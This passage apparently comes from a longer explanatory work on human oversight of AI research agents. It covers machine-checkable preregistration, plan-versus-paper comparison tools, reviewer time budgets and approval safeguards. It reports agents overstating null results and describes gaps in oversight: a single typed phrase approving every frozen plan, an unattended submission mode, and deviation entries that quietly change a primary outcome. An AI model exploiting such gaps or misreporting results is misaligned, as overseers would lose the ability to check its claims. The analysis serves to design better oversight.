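Software can do more of the checking if the plan is machine-readable. In 2021 Lakens and Lisa DeBruine proposed writing hypothesis tests so that a computer can determine whether the result supports the prediction. They built a prototype package, *scienceverse*, for the programming language R. The plan's author states the hypothesis, the analysis and the numerical criteria, then specifies which combination of criteria would support the hypothesis and which would count against it.

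For the minimum-wage study, the plan might specify a 95% confidence interval for the percentage change in employment and these rules:

- **Supported:** the whole interval is below zero.
- **Contradicted:** the whole interval is above −1%, so any fall is smaller than 1%.
- **Inconclusive:** neither condition holds.

The plan would also need a rule for an interval that lies entirely between −1% and zero, because it meets both conditions. A human reader could easily miss that overlap, but software can detect it before the freeze. If the interval runs from −1.5% to 0.7%, the result is inconclusive, and the agent can't present it as proof that the wage rise had no effect. The 936 agents often made that mistake. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect.

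A plan in this format contains a frozen decision rule, which would help prevent the reversed verdicts Alizadeh and colleagues found. But software can't check whether 1% is a sensible threshold.

### Comparing the plan with the paper

Comparing a plan with a finished paper is harder, because both are usually prose. RegCheck, a tool by Jamie Cummins and colleagues, uses a language model to find the passages in a registration and a paper that are relevant to each feature the user wants to compare. The user then judges whether the passages agree. Leaving that judgement to the user seems right, since Luo and colleagues' automatic flaw detector did no better than chance when it had only the finished paper.

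Exact comparison works for text that nobody should have changed. *prereg* can show, line by line, where someone has edited a registered plan, but it can't interpret new text. For plans that researchers froze by an older method, it allows dated entries under a heading such as "Deviations". According to its documentation, an entry that changed the primary outcome would pass as an ordinary log entry if it named no new hypothesis.

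Agents can make the comparison easier by linking their papers to their files. The 936 agents kept a ledger connecting 1.92 million reported numbers to the output behind them, and according to Maier, agents that audited headline findings reproduced every claim they tested. If the output also includes the hash of the frozen script, software can trace a number in the paper back to the plan, but a reader still has to check whether the conclusion goes further than the number supports.

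### Human time and the number of plans

A study in HLER takes 20 to 25 minutes and costs $0.80 to $1.50 in model fees. At 25 minutes each, one copy of HLER running continuously would finish 57 studies a day. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long people spent at the gates. If each decision took ten minutes, about as long as researchers spent on each proposal in the safety benchmark, reviewing a day's studies at all three gates would take more than 28 hours of human time.

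Zhu and colleagues offer a mathematical model of how to divide that attention. The researcher splits a fixed amount of effort between a gate for one stage of the work and general oversight of the whole. The best share for the gate is:

share = (1 ÷ a) × ln(c × n × a ÷ z)

In the formula, n is the number of candidate outputs the agent generates, a and z measure how productive effort is at the gate and in general oversight, respectively, and c rises as the agent's outputs become more alike in quality. If a and z are both 3, c is 2 and the agent generates five candidates, the gate should get 77% of the effort. With ten candidates, it should get almost all of it. Beyond that, the researcher has no more effort to move to the gate. When n is small and the gate is unproductive, the formula gives zero or less, which means the researcher should leave the gate out. Nobody has measured these quantities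 for a real system, so laboratories can't yet use the formula to decide how to staff their gates.

Another approach is to reduce the number of studies. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) proposes that agents compete for a limited computing budget, with independent reviewers choosing among their proposals before any work starts. A person sets the topics and controls the total budget. This resembles a registered report with computing time as the reward, and it would also reduce the number of tests that can produce false positives. But the quality of the selection depends on the reviewers, and the safety benchmark results give little reason to trust current models in that role.

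Software could instead screen every plan, with people reading only a random sample. Reading 1,000 plans at ten minutes each takes 167 hours, while reading 30 takes five. If one plan in ten has a serious fault, a random sample of 30 will include at least one faulty plan 96% of the time. Finding one is enough to warn a laboratory about its agent, provided the readers recognise the fault, but most of the faulty plans would remain uncorrected. A person still needs to read any plan behind a claim that others will rely on.

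A required approval also doesn't guarantee that anyone has read the plan. An agent can use *prereg* to prepare any number of draft registrations, but a person normally has to type a phrase before the tool submits them to OSF. Typing it once can approve every frozen plan in a folder. The tool also has an unattended mode, meant for agents that have already shown a person the plan and received permission, and its log marks these registrations as unattended. The documentation describes the phrase as a guard against accidents and recommends keeping the OSF password token where each use needs a fingerprint or password, which can establish that a person approved the submission but not that they understood the plan.
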